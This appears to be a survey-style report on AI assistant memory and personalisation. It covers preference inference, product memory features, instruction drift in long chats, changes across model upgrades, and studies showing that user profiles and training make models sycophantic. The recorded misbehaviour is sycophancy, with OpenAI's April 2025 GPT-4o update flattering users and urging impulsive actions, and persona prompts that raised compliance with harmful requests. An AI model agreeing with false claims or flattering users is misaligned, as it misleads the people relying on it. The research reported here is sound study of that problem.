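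The evidence from people is limited. Three people edited a small set of drafts to fit preferences the researchers had assigned them. They changed 211 tokens in CIPHER's drafts and 98 in drafts written with the true preference. CIPHER had learned from the simulated user in these tests too, so the tests don't show how well it would infer a real person's preferences.

### Putting a preference model's inferences into words

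CIPHER uses a language model to guess why a user made an edit, and users see the guess only if they look for it. In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) show people the inferences while those people are making choices. They start from the problem in the example of South Africa's president, that a choice does not indicate which difference between the options mattered.

The method first builds a vocabulary for a subject. A language model compares pairs of options, such as two films, writes reasons for choosing each, and condenses the reasons into 10 or 15 named dimensions, such as emotional depth. The model then judges which option in each of many pairs scores higher on each dimension. For each dimension, a regression finds the direction in an embedding model's 4,096 numbers that best matches those judgements. A person's preferences are then represented by one number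 per dimension. Together these numbers make up $\theta$, which here does not mean the assistant's weights.

After each choice, the person sees the strongest inferences as statements graded from something they would rather skip to something they love. In one version of the interface people keep or remove each statement, and in the other they can change the grade. Averaging this feedback gives a second estimate, $\bar\theta$, and the final fit balances the two:

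$$\hat\theta=\arg\min_\theta\;-\sum_t\log\sigma\big((2y_t-1)\,u_t^\top\theta\big)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta\|^2+\frac{\mu}{2}\|\theta-\bar\theta\|^2.$$

Here $u_t$ is the difference between the two options on each dimension, and $y_t$ is 1 if the person chose the first option and 0 otherwise. The first term is the Bradley-Terry loss used in RLHF. The second term keeps the numbers small, and $\mu$ sets how much the feedback counts.

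Suppose a user twice picks a brief, informal answer over a long, formal one. From the choices alone, the model would give equal weight to brevity and informality. If each inference has a value of 1, and the user confirms brevity both times but removes informality once, the feedback averages 1 for brevity and 0.5 for informality (before a rescaling step). The fitted model then gives more weight to brevity than to informality.

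Wojtowicz and colleagues ran two pre-registered experiments, one with 450 people on moral dilemmas and one with 449 on films. Models confined to the named dimensions predicted new choices better than models confined to random ones, and people's edits improved the predictions further. Participants also preferred the resulting profiles in direct comparisons.

Neither experiment used answers from a chat assistant, which may be a harder case. The named dimensions captured 14% to 17% of the variation between options for dilemmas, films and wines, but only 6% for language-model answers. That 6% is about a seventh of what the best possible 15 directions would have captured. A lower share makes it more likely that none of the named dimensions describes a given preference, though it is not necessarily a failure, since most differences between two answers are irrelevant to the choice.

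### Memory in the leading assistants

OpenAI has moved ChatGPT's memory from a list of notes to a summary that software maintains in the background. The first memory feature, released in April 2024, wrote notes only during a conversation and mostly needed a cue such as "remember". OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes the background process, which was added in April 2025 and rebuilt in June 2026. The process draws on many past chats at once and revises the summary as time passes, so that "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes a statement about a past trip. Where the option is available, users can switch back to a list of saved memories.

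Claude now saves memories as separate topics during a chat instead of writing a daily summary, so a deadline changed in one conversation is available in the next. Each project has its own memory, so users can easily keep work preferences out of private chats.

Google's Gemini stores the instructions that a user has written and generates "personalized insights" from past chats (Google, *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, 2026). It can also draw on Gmail, Photos and other Google services if the user connects them. When a user asks for restaurants near the hotel on an upcoming trip, Gemini searches their email for the booking and then for past restaurant reservations. The model issues these searches itself as it works. Claude can search past chats in a similar way on paid plans, and the search appears in the conversation.

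| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material | Past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, uploaded files, connected apps | Topics from chats and from tasks in Cowork, Anthropic's tool for delegated work | Past chats, written instructions, connected Google apps |
| Defaults | Improved memory off in healthcare and regulated workspaces | On for Free, Pro and Max; off for Team and Enterprise | Past-chat memory on; connected apps off |
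| Sensitive subjects | May enter memory if the user mentions them | Health, religion, politics and similar subjects only if the user opts in; criminal history and some other data never | May use sensitive information from chats |
| What users can edit | The summary, saved memories and custom instructions | Every topic | Written instructions and, for some users, a memory summary |
| Chats that leave no memory | Temporary chats | Incognito chats | Temporary chats |

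The ChatGPT entries are based on OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, which describes the editable summary as a high-level view that may leave things out. A user who corrects the summary may therefore not have seen everything that can affect an answer. The information on Gemini's default comes from Google's *Gemini launches new personalisation features in the UK*, which also announced a tool for importing memories from other companies' assistants. Gemini's summary is the newest of these controls. Keverenge (2026), in *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary to let you see and edit*, reported in November that it was officially for adults in the United States with a paid plan, but also worked in a browser on a free account elsewhere.

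### From an informal chat to a letter to a court

Suppose that a user planning a dinner asks the assistant to keep its replies informal. A week later, the same user asks for a letter to a court requesting a new hearing date. Between the two requests and after the second, the system has to make eight decisions:

1. Whether to save the request at all. It may have applied only to that chat. A system that waits for the word "remember" would save nothing, while one that saves on its own has to guess.
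2. Whose preference it is. If the user was drafting an invitation to a teenage nephew, the informality was for the nephew's benefit. Venkatachary lists this kind of confusion among Gemini's known problems, with the example of a user who buys heavy metal tickets for a brother and then gets concert suggestions.
3. How to word it. "Prefers informal writing" covers the court letter, while "likes the assistant to chat informally" does not. CIPHER would store the dinner message's embedding as well, which preserves some of the context.
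4. How to merge it with what is already there. If the store contains "writes formal emails at work", $U$ could overwrite that entry, keep both or combine them into a rule about when each applies.
5. What to retrieve. A search by similarity may well return the note about work emails, since an email is more like a letter than a dinner plan is, and leave out the note about informality. A system that inserts all general preferences would return both.
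6. How to present it to the model. CIPHER's prompt said that the preference "must be used", which is risky here. Software could instead label the note as background, for use where it fits.
7. Whether to follow it in this answer. The sensible result is a formal letter with a casual message above it, because the user reads the message and the court reads the letter. Google calls the corresponding failure "tunnel vision": its model sometimes relies on a personal detail where it is not appropriate, for instance by filling an Australian itinerary with coffee shops because the user likes them.
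8. What to learn from the outcome. If the draft begins "Hi there" and the user changes this to "To the Court", the edit could mean that the user wants formal letters to courts, formal letters to any institution, or formal writing in general. If the system stores the broadest reading, its next message about dinner may be as stiff as the letter.

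## How stable are the changes that prompts and stored preferences make?

Stability partly means that a stored preference has no effect where it doesn't fit. A preference for informality, for example, should not make a letter to a court informal. A preference can also weaken as a conversation gets longer, work in one wording but not another, or have a different effect after the developer replaces the model.

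### Long conversations

In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) made an early measurement of how system prompts lose their effect during a conversation. They had two copies of a chatbot talk to each other, each under its own system prompt, such as "Always reply in French". At each point in the conversation, they swapped in a test question and checked whether the answer still followed the prompt. Obedience fell clearly within eight rounds, and the chatbot began to follow its partner's instruction as well. Li and colleagues suspected that the cause was what they called attention decay. A model builds each new token from a weighted mix of the earlier ones, and in a small Llama model the weight on the system prompt dropped with every turn. This drop coincided with the fall in obedience, but that doesn't prove that one caused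 the other.

Newer models drift too. *SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models in simulated 50-turn conversations, using constraints collected from real chats, such as "All responses must be snarky". When the user gave one constraint at the start, the share of answers that obeyed it fell by 26% on average between the first turn and the last. It fell by 38% with three constraints given together and by 63% with three introduced one at a time. For the best model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the declines were about 12%, 25% and 40%.

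The software cut the oldest turns once a conversation outgrew a model's context, which may explain part of the decline with a single constraint. But accuracy also fell by 27% in a mixed condition where every active constraint was at most 15 turns old. When the user replaced an old constraint with a new one, accuracy returned to its first-turn level, even at turn 41, and then declined faster than before. Long conversations therefore make models worse at following older instructions, rather than at following instructions in general.

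A prompt's effect seems to weaken over a long conversation, and the model's trained behaviour returns. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) gave seven models the roles of eight fictional characters for more than 100 rounds, all well within the models' context limits. The characters' answers and personality scores became more like those of the same model with no role, especially when the user wanted practical help instead of an interview with the character. One benefit was that the characters' rate of complying with harmful requests, which was higher at first, also moved closer to that of the model with no role.

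Reminders can reduce persona drift, but only partly. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two open models play a student with ADHD for 28 turns. Four models rated the student's symptoms on a scale from 0 to 54. Without reminders, the average rating fell from 27.5 to 7.6. The table shows how much each kind of reminder slowed the decline after the first eight turns.

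| Reminder | Slower decline | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 7.6 |
| Two sentences telling the model to remember its persona | 22–27% | 10.6–10.9 |
| The full description again | 35–38% | 12.9–13.2 |
| A new instruction about the behaviour that had drifted | 87% | 18.9 |

Sending reminders only after drift appeared worked no better than sending them on a fixed schedule. Each reminder stayed in the context for only one reply. On the fixed schedule with the full description, the score on average rose by 0.8 points over stretches that included a reminder and fell by 5.2 points over the others.

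This suggests that a preference memory could hold up better than a system prompt in a long chat if the software puts the stored text beside every new request. None of these studies measured that directly. *CoReflect* (2026), a framework for evaluating chatbots, found that personalisation scores fell as conversations grew longer, though less than task-completion scores.

It is also unclear where drift ends. According to Leins and colleagues, *Drift No More?* (2025) found that drift approaches a limit, whereas the students in their own study who received no reminders were still drifting at turn 28. The two studies measure different things. In one of the tasks in *Drift No More?*, the user first asks for a formal academic tone and later for a more conversational one, so some of what counts as drift is the model following the user's latest instruction.

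Trained behaviour doesn't depend on a prompt, but it can also shift during a conversation. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) used the familiar subtraction method to build a vector that runs from other roles towards a model's default assistant persona. It then tracked three open models along this vector for up to 15 turns, with no system prompt. The models stayed close to the assistant end when they helped with programming or writing, but moved away from it when users talked through emotional problems or discussed the nature of AI. The user's latest message predicted a model's position fairly well, which suggests that the subject mattered more than the length of the conversation. Because the study measured internal activity, it shows less directly than the other studies how much the models' answers changed.

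### Subjects where the preference does not belong

Even a stored preference that never faded would cause problems if it appeared in every answer. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (October 2026), participants recruited through Prolific, a site for paid studies, judged answers that drew on their own memories. Each participant ran a prompt in their own ChatGPT account to produce an editable profile and a list of recent requests, then added events from the past month.

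For each request, software retrieved nine memory entries. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Opus 5 then wrote one answer with the entries and one without. Participants chose which of the two unlabelled answers they would rather receive. After quality checks, 821 judgements from 87 people remained.

| Condition | Preferred the answer with memory | Preferred the answer without | About the same |
|---|---|---|---|
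| Conservative prompt: use memories only if they meaningfully improve the answer | 43.3% | 40.6% | 16.1% |
| Ordinary prompt: use them where relevant and appropriate | 38.7% | 41.9% | 19.4% |
| Aggressive prompt: use them whenever possible | 34.6% | 49.3% | 16.2% |
| GPT-5.2, ordinary prompt | 44.1% | 34.9% | 21.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, ordinary prompt | 30.7% | 59.5% | 9.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, ordinary prompt | 48.1% | 36.5% | 15.4% |

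The 821 judgements were spread over three prompts, so the three-point gaps in the first two rows could easily be due to chance. The gap of almost 15 points under the aggressive prompt is less likely to be, and so is Gemini's. Memory seems to have neither helped nor hurt on average, and pushing a model to use it seems to have made answers worse.

One participant asked whether to watch "them" in one sitting or over several evenings. The answer with memory identified "them" as a trilogy of Spider-Man films, and the participant slightly preferred it to the answer without memory. Another participant asked when to work on a presentation. The answer with memory suggested noon, their most productive time according to their profile, but they much preferred the answer without memory. The memory was accurate and on topic in both cases.

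The researchers selected the 15 requests per person for which memory changed the answer most, so the sample doesn't represent everyday use, which includes many requests where memory changes nothing. People's choices were also noisy. When ten participants judged the same pairs again three days later, they picked the same answer 68% of the time. Participants tended to prefer longer answers and answers with more headings, and both length and number of headings predicted their choices more strongly than the relevance of the memories did.

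The study's results are a reason to distrust automatic tests of memory. When people clearly preferred one answer in a pair, they chose the one produced with memory 45% of the time. GPT-5.2, judging with the memories in view, chose it 67% of the time.

*BenchPreS* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tests a situation similar to the court letter. The benchmark has ten invented users, each with about 150 stored facts and five preferences, such as a humorous tone, bold formatting or a nickname. The model writes to 39 formal recipients on each user's behalf, for example to a tax official about a discrepancy. Human annotators decided beforehand which preferences suited each message, accepting bold formatting but not jokes in the letter to the tax official. A judge model then checked all 1,950 combinations of user, message and preference. The misapplication rate is the share of unsuitable preferences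 that appeared anyway, and the appropriate application rate is the share of suitable ones that appeared.

| Model | Misapplied | Appropriately applied | Misapplied, with added instruction | Appropriately applied, with added instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.5% | 88.7% | 12.8% | 84.9% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 61.2% | 87.6% | 40.7% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53.0% | 87.9% | 14.0% | 84.8% |
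| GPT-5.2 | 41.0% | 87.3% | 21.5% | 86.6% |

With the default prompt, Gemini 3 Pro used unsuitable preferences almost as often as suitable ones. A reasoning version of Qwen3 used unsuitable preferences slightly more often. All ten models in the full test could recite the stored preferences perfectly, so they had not missed any. Turning on explicit reasoning made the models use both suitable and unsuitable preferences more often, presumably because they followed every instruction they could find more thoroughly.

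The last two columns show the effect of telling the model to include preferences that suit the task and leave out the others. Gemini and Claude improved greatly, while their appropriate use of preferences fell by only three or four points. Those models could evidently tell the two kinds of preference apart most of the time once the prompt asked them to. But as Yoon and colleagues stress, the instruction didn't fully solve the problem. If a letter had three preferences to leave out, and errors were independent, a misapplication rate of 12.8% would mean that about a third of such letters included at least one of them.

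BenchPreS puts the whole profile in front of the model, while Hu, Long and colleagues (2026), in *OP-Bench*, also tested the software that retrieves memories. OP-Bench has 1,700 items based on long dialogues with 20 users, and it covers three faults:

- irrelevance, where an answer brings up personal details that the question doesn't call for;
- repetition, where answers to different questions keep returning to the same details;
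- sycophancy, where the answer gives way to the user's beliefs or to false memories.

Hu and colleagues tested six models without memory and with four memory systems. Every memory system lowered the overall score, by 26% to 61%. GPT-4o-mini's overall score was 83 out of 100 without memory, 56 with plain retrieval of past text, and 40 with MemU, a system that writes summaries. On questions unrelated to the user's interests, its scores were 99.9, 77.6 and 38.0, respectively.

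A model without memory can hardly fail the irrelevance test, so these scores measure the drawbacks of memory but not its benefits. MEMOS, another elaborate system, did far better than plain retrieval on a separate test of recall, but worse on OP-Bench. The poor scores seem to have two causes that work together. The retrieval software usually returned something even when nothing in the store was relevant, and the models then gave each memory token more than twice as much attention as each token of the user's question.

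System prompts also affect more than intended, since they apply to every request in a product. For example, a line about brevity in Claude Code's system prompt apparently made the model somewhat worse at programming.

Training can also spread a preference beyond the setting where it was rewarded. ChatGPT used to offer a "Nerdy" personality, which had its own system prompt calling for playful language, according to Gizmodo's *The goblins came back to haunt us*. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* explains that training for this personality unintentionally gave high rewards to metaphors with creatures in them. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that Nerdy produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins, which works out to roughly 80 times as many mentions per response as in other modes. It also reports that a feedback loop in training spread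 the habit to those modes, so users who had never chosen Nerdy saw some of it too.

### Different words for the same preference

There is less direct evidence on rewording. *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (Xu and Wu, 2026) cites a study in which versions of GPT-4o followed instructions less accurately when researchers paraphrased the prompts. How well a system prompt works therefore depends partly on its exact wording, and an operator who rephrases it should test it again. The large effects in BenchPreS and the memory study can't be attributed to rewording alone, because the researchers also changed what the prompt asked for.

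Memory systems reword preferences routinely, whenever they condense a chat into a note or merge two entries. Goyal and Ray (2026), in *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?*, measured how much gets lost. They had two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, condense invented histories into notes. In a calibration run, Qwen's notes kept 86% of the passages needed for later questions, and Llama's kept 64%. Rewriting notes in the style of the model that would read them recovered nothing, although Goyal and Ray tested this only partially. What a note leaves out seems to matter more than how it phrases the rest. That result concerns facts with one right answer. For preferences, a small change of phrasing can also change the scope, as with the note about informality. (Translation is a special case of rewording, and prompts came through it well in SteerScope.)

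A preference trained into the weights has no stored wording to paraphrase, but its effect can depend on how the user frames a request. In *The Assistant Axis*, three open models gave harmful answers to 0.5% to 4.5% of harmful questions asked directly, and to 65% to 89% when a system prompt first told the model to play a character likely to comply. Those prompts were designed to defeat the training, so ordinary paraphrases should have a much smaller effect.

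### The same text under a new model

Hosted model versions usually last 12 to 18 months after general release, according to *AI Assurance* (2026), a guide to testing business software. The guide warns that a replacement may follow some instructions more strictly than the old model or interpret an ambiguous phrase differently.

Xu and Wu measured this on three successive OpenAI models, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They sent each model the same 900 test items 50 times. The set included 300 prompts from IFBench, which checks whether answers obey precise instructions. They counted an item as reliably changed if its success rate moved by at least 20 percentage points and the change was statistically significant. When they shuffled the answers between models to see what chance would produce, no items met this standard.

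| Upgrade | Change in IFBench accuracy | Prompts reliably better | Prompts reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | +1.9 points | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | −3.9 points | 6.7% | 13.3% |

Even the upgrade that improved the average made results reliably worse for one prompt in twelve. Almost all of the later decline came from errors in exact formatting, since accuracy fell by only 0.04 points under a looser check that ignores surface details. A person reading the answers might not notice these errors, but they would matter to a program that expects a fixed format.

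How a prompt is written affects how well it keeps working when the model changes. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) tested two prompts for grading search results across successive versions of six model families. In nearly all the families, a detailed, rubric-based prompt lost more of its earlier correct judgements than a simpler one. Adapting prompts to a new model can also take time. *Prompt Migration* (2025) reports that the software company Tursio took a couple of months to do this the first time, and that a fixed routine of testing and rewriting cut this to a couple of weeks.

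For memory, Goyal and Ray had each of their two models answer questions from notes that the other had written.

| Model answering | Accuracy with its own notes | Accuracy with the other model's notes |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37.6% | 47.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 47.2% | 33.9% |

Both did better with notes written by Qwen, so the quality of the note-writer explains most of the change. When the models instead filled in records with fixed fields, such as a project, the word "deadline" and a date, accuracy changed by at most about a tenth of a point. Fixed fields suited these invented histories, but they would suit a simple fact like "deadline: Friday" better than a preference like "likes a bit of humour, except with clients".

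An upgrade can also damage retrieval. Replacing the embedding model and recomputing every stored embedding raised accuracy by 11.9 points. Recomputing only half of them raised it by 5.0, and the system reported no error. Goyal and Ray also tried to repair notes for the new model. In 48 attempts using the notes alone, they never recovered 90% of the accuracy of fresh notes. With the original history, Qwen reached that level in 34 of 48 attempts, while Llama always ran out of space before it finished. An assistant that keeps the conversation in which a user stated a preference can therefore reinterpret the preference later, with some loss of privacy.

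Even if stored preferences are unchanged, they may have a different effect on a different model. In BenchPreS, Gemini 3 Pro misapplied preferences from the same profiles about twice as often as GPT-5.2. Because these are rival products rather than successive versions of one, the result applies most directly to users who move a memory file from one assistant to another.

A preference trained through RLHF doesn't carry over to a new model by itself. The developer has to train it into each one, and the model also picks up anything else that the training rewards. This is how OpenAI's April 2025 update accidentally made GPT-4o sycophantic. Another unintended habit developed more slowly. Mentions of goblins by OpenAI's models rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, and the habit was still there in early tests of GPT-5.5. OpenAI says that it developed gradually, without the sudden drop in a test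 score that usually exposes a fault. Xu and Wu also found differences between trained versions, though outsiders can't tell how much of them comes from RLHF rather than other changes.

Behaviour trained into the weights works without a reminder in a long chat, but when the developer changes it, it changes for everyone who uses that model, including people who liked the old behaviour and have no setting to restore it. Stored text stays the same through an upgrade, and its owner can read it, but its effect depends on the new model's defaults. If a user saved "answer briefly" because the old model was wordy, and the developer trains the next model to be terse, the same instruction may produce answers that are too short to be useful.

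An operator can look for such changes by running the old prompts and some sample profiles several times on both models before switching. Xu and Wu cite earlier work on small open models in which a single run missed 42% of the items that had reliably changed and falsely flagged 25% of those that had not.

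## Do user profiles make models agree too readily, and how does that compare with training?

A stored profile often records a user's beliefs as well as their preferred writing style. A model that sees those beliefs may agree with them when it should object. OP-Bench lists this among the faults of memory. Training on people's preferences can cause the same sycophancy without a profile. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, studied both causes with the same grader, but the experiments were too different to show which matters more.

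### Why someone has to check the claim first

When a user writes that 18 − 12 = 5 and the model agrees, *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) calls this sycophantic agreement. If the user had written 6, the same reply would have been genuine agreement. A sycophancy test that only counts how often a model agrees doesn't distinguish the two, and a model that disputed everything would get the best score.

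Bhattacharjee and colleagues therefore label each claim before they grade any answer. A claim can be valid, partly valid, invalid, unsupported, contested, a matter of values, or unverifiable (for example, "My boss yelled at me today"). A judge model then rates how far the answer agrees with the claim, from 0 for a strong challenge to 6 for explicit validation. It also flags inappropriate agreement when the answer fails to challenge a claim that needed correcting. The judge matched the majority of three human labellers on 92% of 299 answers, though the labellers had co-written the study and had discussed their disagreements. On 99 further examples, it matched the agreed verdict of five experts 93% of the time.

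The SycoDrift test set has 3,298 messages, each designed to get the model to agree with a doubtful claim and suited to one of 953 invented users.

### What human raters choose

RLHF learns from comparisons between answers, so Bhattacharjee and colleagues looked for a bias towards agreement in three public datasets.

| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap (points) |
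|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 1.5 |

When two answers differed in how agreeable they were, people chose the more agreeable one about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52% of the time in Community Alignment. Some of this preference is deserved, because some of the claims being agreed with were valid. For valid factual claims, the gap in favor of the more agreeable answer was above 14 points in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. For invalid claims about moral or personal matters, it was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 in HH-RLHF. In Community Alignment it was −2.3, so raters slightly preferred the less agreeable answer.

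The raters' different tasks may explain part of the difference. Chatbot Arena's voters choose for themselves between competing models, while Community Alignment samples people in five countries to study how their values differ. The amount of sycophancy a developer gets may therefore depend on which dataset they train on.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train a model on these comparisons. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* works out what training would do with such a bias, and shows that the effect is much smaller for a model that rarely agreed with false claims to begin with. If answers agreeing with a false claim score 0.5 points above answers correcting it, and the tilt is $\lambda=1$, a model that agreed 20% of the time would agree 29% of the time after training, while one that agreed 1% of the time would agree 1.6% of the time.

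The paper also derives the smallest penalty on agreement that keeps sycophancy from rising. In this example, the penalty is 0.5 points for every answer that agrees with the false claim. But the developer has to know which claims are false, because the same penalty on true claims would make the model less likely to confirm that 18 − 12 is 6.

### Training against an AI judge's rubric

Developers also have AI models rate answers using a written rubric. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested whether a well-meant rubric could encourage sycophancy. They selected 20 values that seemed likely to do so, such as supportiveness and social harmony, from a list of about 3,600. For each value, Claude Opus wrote one rubric that emphasised it and another that prioritised its opposite. The request to Claude never mentioned sycophancy, but the social harmony rubric rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections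 even when the user is factually wrong".

They then trained Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, for 1,000 steps under each rubric. Models trained on rubrics that emphasised a value agreed inappropriately 39.88% of the time, compared with 36.93% for those trained on rubrics that suppressed one, a difference of 2.95 points. The difference was in the same direction in all 20 pairs. A neutral rubric gave 37.89%, so emphasising a value added about two points and suppressing it removed about one. The difference between the emphasising and suppressing rubrics was 1.66 points after 500 steps and had not levelled off by the end of training.

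Twenty randomly picked values gave differences in both directions. The experiment shows that an innocent-looking rubric can make a model more sycophantic, but not how often that happens in practice.

### A profile just before the question

To test personalisation, Bhattacharjee and colleagues ran SycoDrift on 14 models from five developers, including Claude, GPT, Gemini and Llama models. They compared the answers with and without a one-paragraph user profile in the system prompt. They also tried other kinds of added text, all fixed in advance.

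| Text before the question | Change in inappropriate agreement (points) |
|---|---|
| Matching user's profile | +6.97 |
| A different user's profile | Little change |
| 32,000 tokens of unrelated mathematics, science and coding | −1.45 |
| 32,000 tokens with personal conversation, no profile | +1.70 to +2.55 |
| Matching profile, then the unrelated text | +2.42 |
| Matching profile, then that user's conversation | +3.53 |

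The matching profile raised inappropriate agreement in all 14 models, from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. The second and third rows show that not just any profile or long text would have had this effect. Each message was about something that mattered to its invented user, so the matching profile was more likely to be relevant to the claim. Memory software that searches for entries similar to the request would also tend to supply this kind of text.

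The profile had less effect when 32,000 tokens separated it from the question, much as system prompts fade in long chats. Compared with the same text without a profile, it added 3.87 points when the intervening text was the unrelated material and 1.82 when it was the user's own conversation, which probably revealed much of what the profile contained. A memory system that inserts the profile beside every new request would avoid the fading but keep the profile where it causes the most sycophancy.

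The user's manner affected inappropriate agreement more than the profile did. Without any added text, models agreed inappropriately with 34.2% of messages from users who seemed closed to disagreement and 14.0% of messages from users who invited it.

### Why the two figures are not a ranking

The figures of 6.97 for profiles and 2.95 for training do not prove that profiles cause more sycophancy than training. The training figure comes from one model with 3 billion weights, while the profile figure is an average over 14 models, most of them much larger. The researchers chose the rubrics for their likely effect, which raises the training figure, but they stopped while the difference was still growing, which lowers it. The baselines also differ, since 2.95 is the distance between two opposed rubrics and 6.97 is the distance from having no profile.

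Neither experiment measures RLHF itself, because an AI judge supplied the training feedback. Language models also generated the users and their messages, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues expect profiles to have a smaller effect with real people, who reveal less about themselves, and less clearly. The gaps of 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 points are in yet another unit, because they measure which answers people chose rather than how often a model was sycophantic.

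Training and profiles are also hard to treat as competing causes, because a model's training probably determines much of how a profile affects it. All 14 models had already been through their developers' training, and the same profiles moved one by 0.3 points and another by 21.4.

### Real conversations

For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2026), 38 students at American colleges took their everyday questions to a chatbot for two weeks, asking about 90 each. The researchers then asked five models for advice on ten personal dilemmas, adapted from a Reddit forum where readers had judged the person asking to be in the wrong. They counted an answer as sycophantic if it did not even hint that the person was at fault. The changes are in percentage points.

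| Model | Sycophantic without context | Change with memory profile | Change with the user's conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +45 | +12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +33 | +2 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +16 | +4 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | No significant change | +25 |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

For the first three models, a short profile increased agreement more than the whole conversation it summarised. However, the profile came with an instruction to personalise the answer, and Jain and colleagues suggest this instruction may matter more than the information about the user. Similarly, in the Prolific study of memory, a prompt that pushed models to use memories whenever possible seemed to make answers worse.

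Both studies find that personal material makes most models more agreeable, though by widely varying amounts, but their results differ for text unrelated to the user. Jain and colleagues also tested machine-written conversations about facts and writing tasks, which contained nothing about the user. These raised sycophancy by 5 points in GPT 4.1 Mini, 9 in Gemini 2.5 Pro and 15 in Llama 4 Scout, whereas the technical material in SycoDrift lowered it slightly. The Llama figure is less reliable because the model produced gibberish when given more than half of these conversations, and the researchers excluded those cases. The remaining difference may come from the kind of text, since technical questions may make a model more critical than friendly exchanges do, but neither group tested the other's material.

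Jain and colleagues also looked at whether models slanted their explanations of political topics towards the user's views. Participants rated the explanations as closer to their own views only to the extent that the model had guessed their politics correctly. Having the user's conversations in the context was not enough to cause the slant.

### Adviser or debating partner

A profile can even make a model less deferential. In *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, Kelley and Riedl (2026) gave nine models randomly generated user profiles with details such as age, education and personality. A judge model compared each answer with one written without the profile. An even split in its verdicts would mean the profile made no difference.

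On open questions about personal life, the judge found the personalised answer more emotionally validating in 66% of pairs, but more accepting of the user's view of the problem in only 27%. The models therefore used the description of the user to question that view. In debates, by contrast, when the user disagreed with the model's argument, the personalised reply was more open to the user's side 73% of the time. Neutral text in place of the description had no such effect.

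Kelley and Riedl attribute this to the model's role. They suggest that an adviser uses personal details to diagnose a problem, while a peer uses them to get along. The explanation fits, but the two tasks differ in other ways, including whether the model had a position to defend. In a longer test with ten rounds of argument, a description alone did not make the model abandon its position significantly more often. The model gave way more often when its opponent argued from personal experience.

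Kelley and Riedl also used dilemmas from the Reddit forum that Jain and colleagues drew on. Personalised answers were warmer and more hedged, but the models blamed the user just as often. The most likely reason this conflicts with Jain and colleagues' result is that the models received random traits with no instruction to use them, rather than a summary of someone's real conversations. Such traits are closer to SycoDrift's mismatched profiles, which also had little effect.

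### Beliefs in memory

Kelley and Riedl found no systematic effect of personalisation on factual exam questions. Their user descriptions contained no beliefs about the answers, but a preference memory may contain them. *MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested factual questions where the user's earlier remarks pointed to a wrong answer. DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered 74% correctly without memory and 56% to 63% with seven memory systems. A smaller model, Qwen3-8B, fell from 49% to between 26% and 36%.

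The software that writes the memories can make this worse. *Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark in which a simulated user voices a mistaken view in one conversation, and the model later faces a question on the same subject. The benchmark measures how often the model abandons an answer it had previously got right for the one the user's view implies. On moral questions, GPT-5.2 did this 5.7% of the time with the whole earlier conversation in its context, and 41.2% of the time with memories extracted by Mem0.

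Bensal and colleagues trace most of the increase to extraction, which tends to keep the user's claim and discard the assistant's correction. When the simulated user accepted the correction, the rate with Mem0 fell from about 42% to 7%. Although most people agree on the answers to the moral questions, models gave way on them much more readily than on facts. On science and medicine, no memory system raised GPT-5.2's rate above 4%.

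### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Training and, in some cases, memory contributed to the best-known case of sycophancy in a product, the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew within days. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI believes that its changes to training, including a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

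Adding a useful signal can tip a model toward agreement, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the main signal scores a correction 1 point above agreement, while users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings score agreement 2 points above a correction. If the ratings get 20% of the weight and the main signal gets the rest, the correction leads by 0.4 points. If the ratings get 40%, agreement leads by 0.2 points. OpenAI has not published the real weights.

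None of OpenAI's release tests measured sycophancy. The standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. But OpenAI judged such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback used in training, so a model that won approval by agreeing would do well in both. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead based on the users' reactions.

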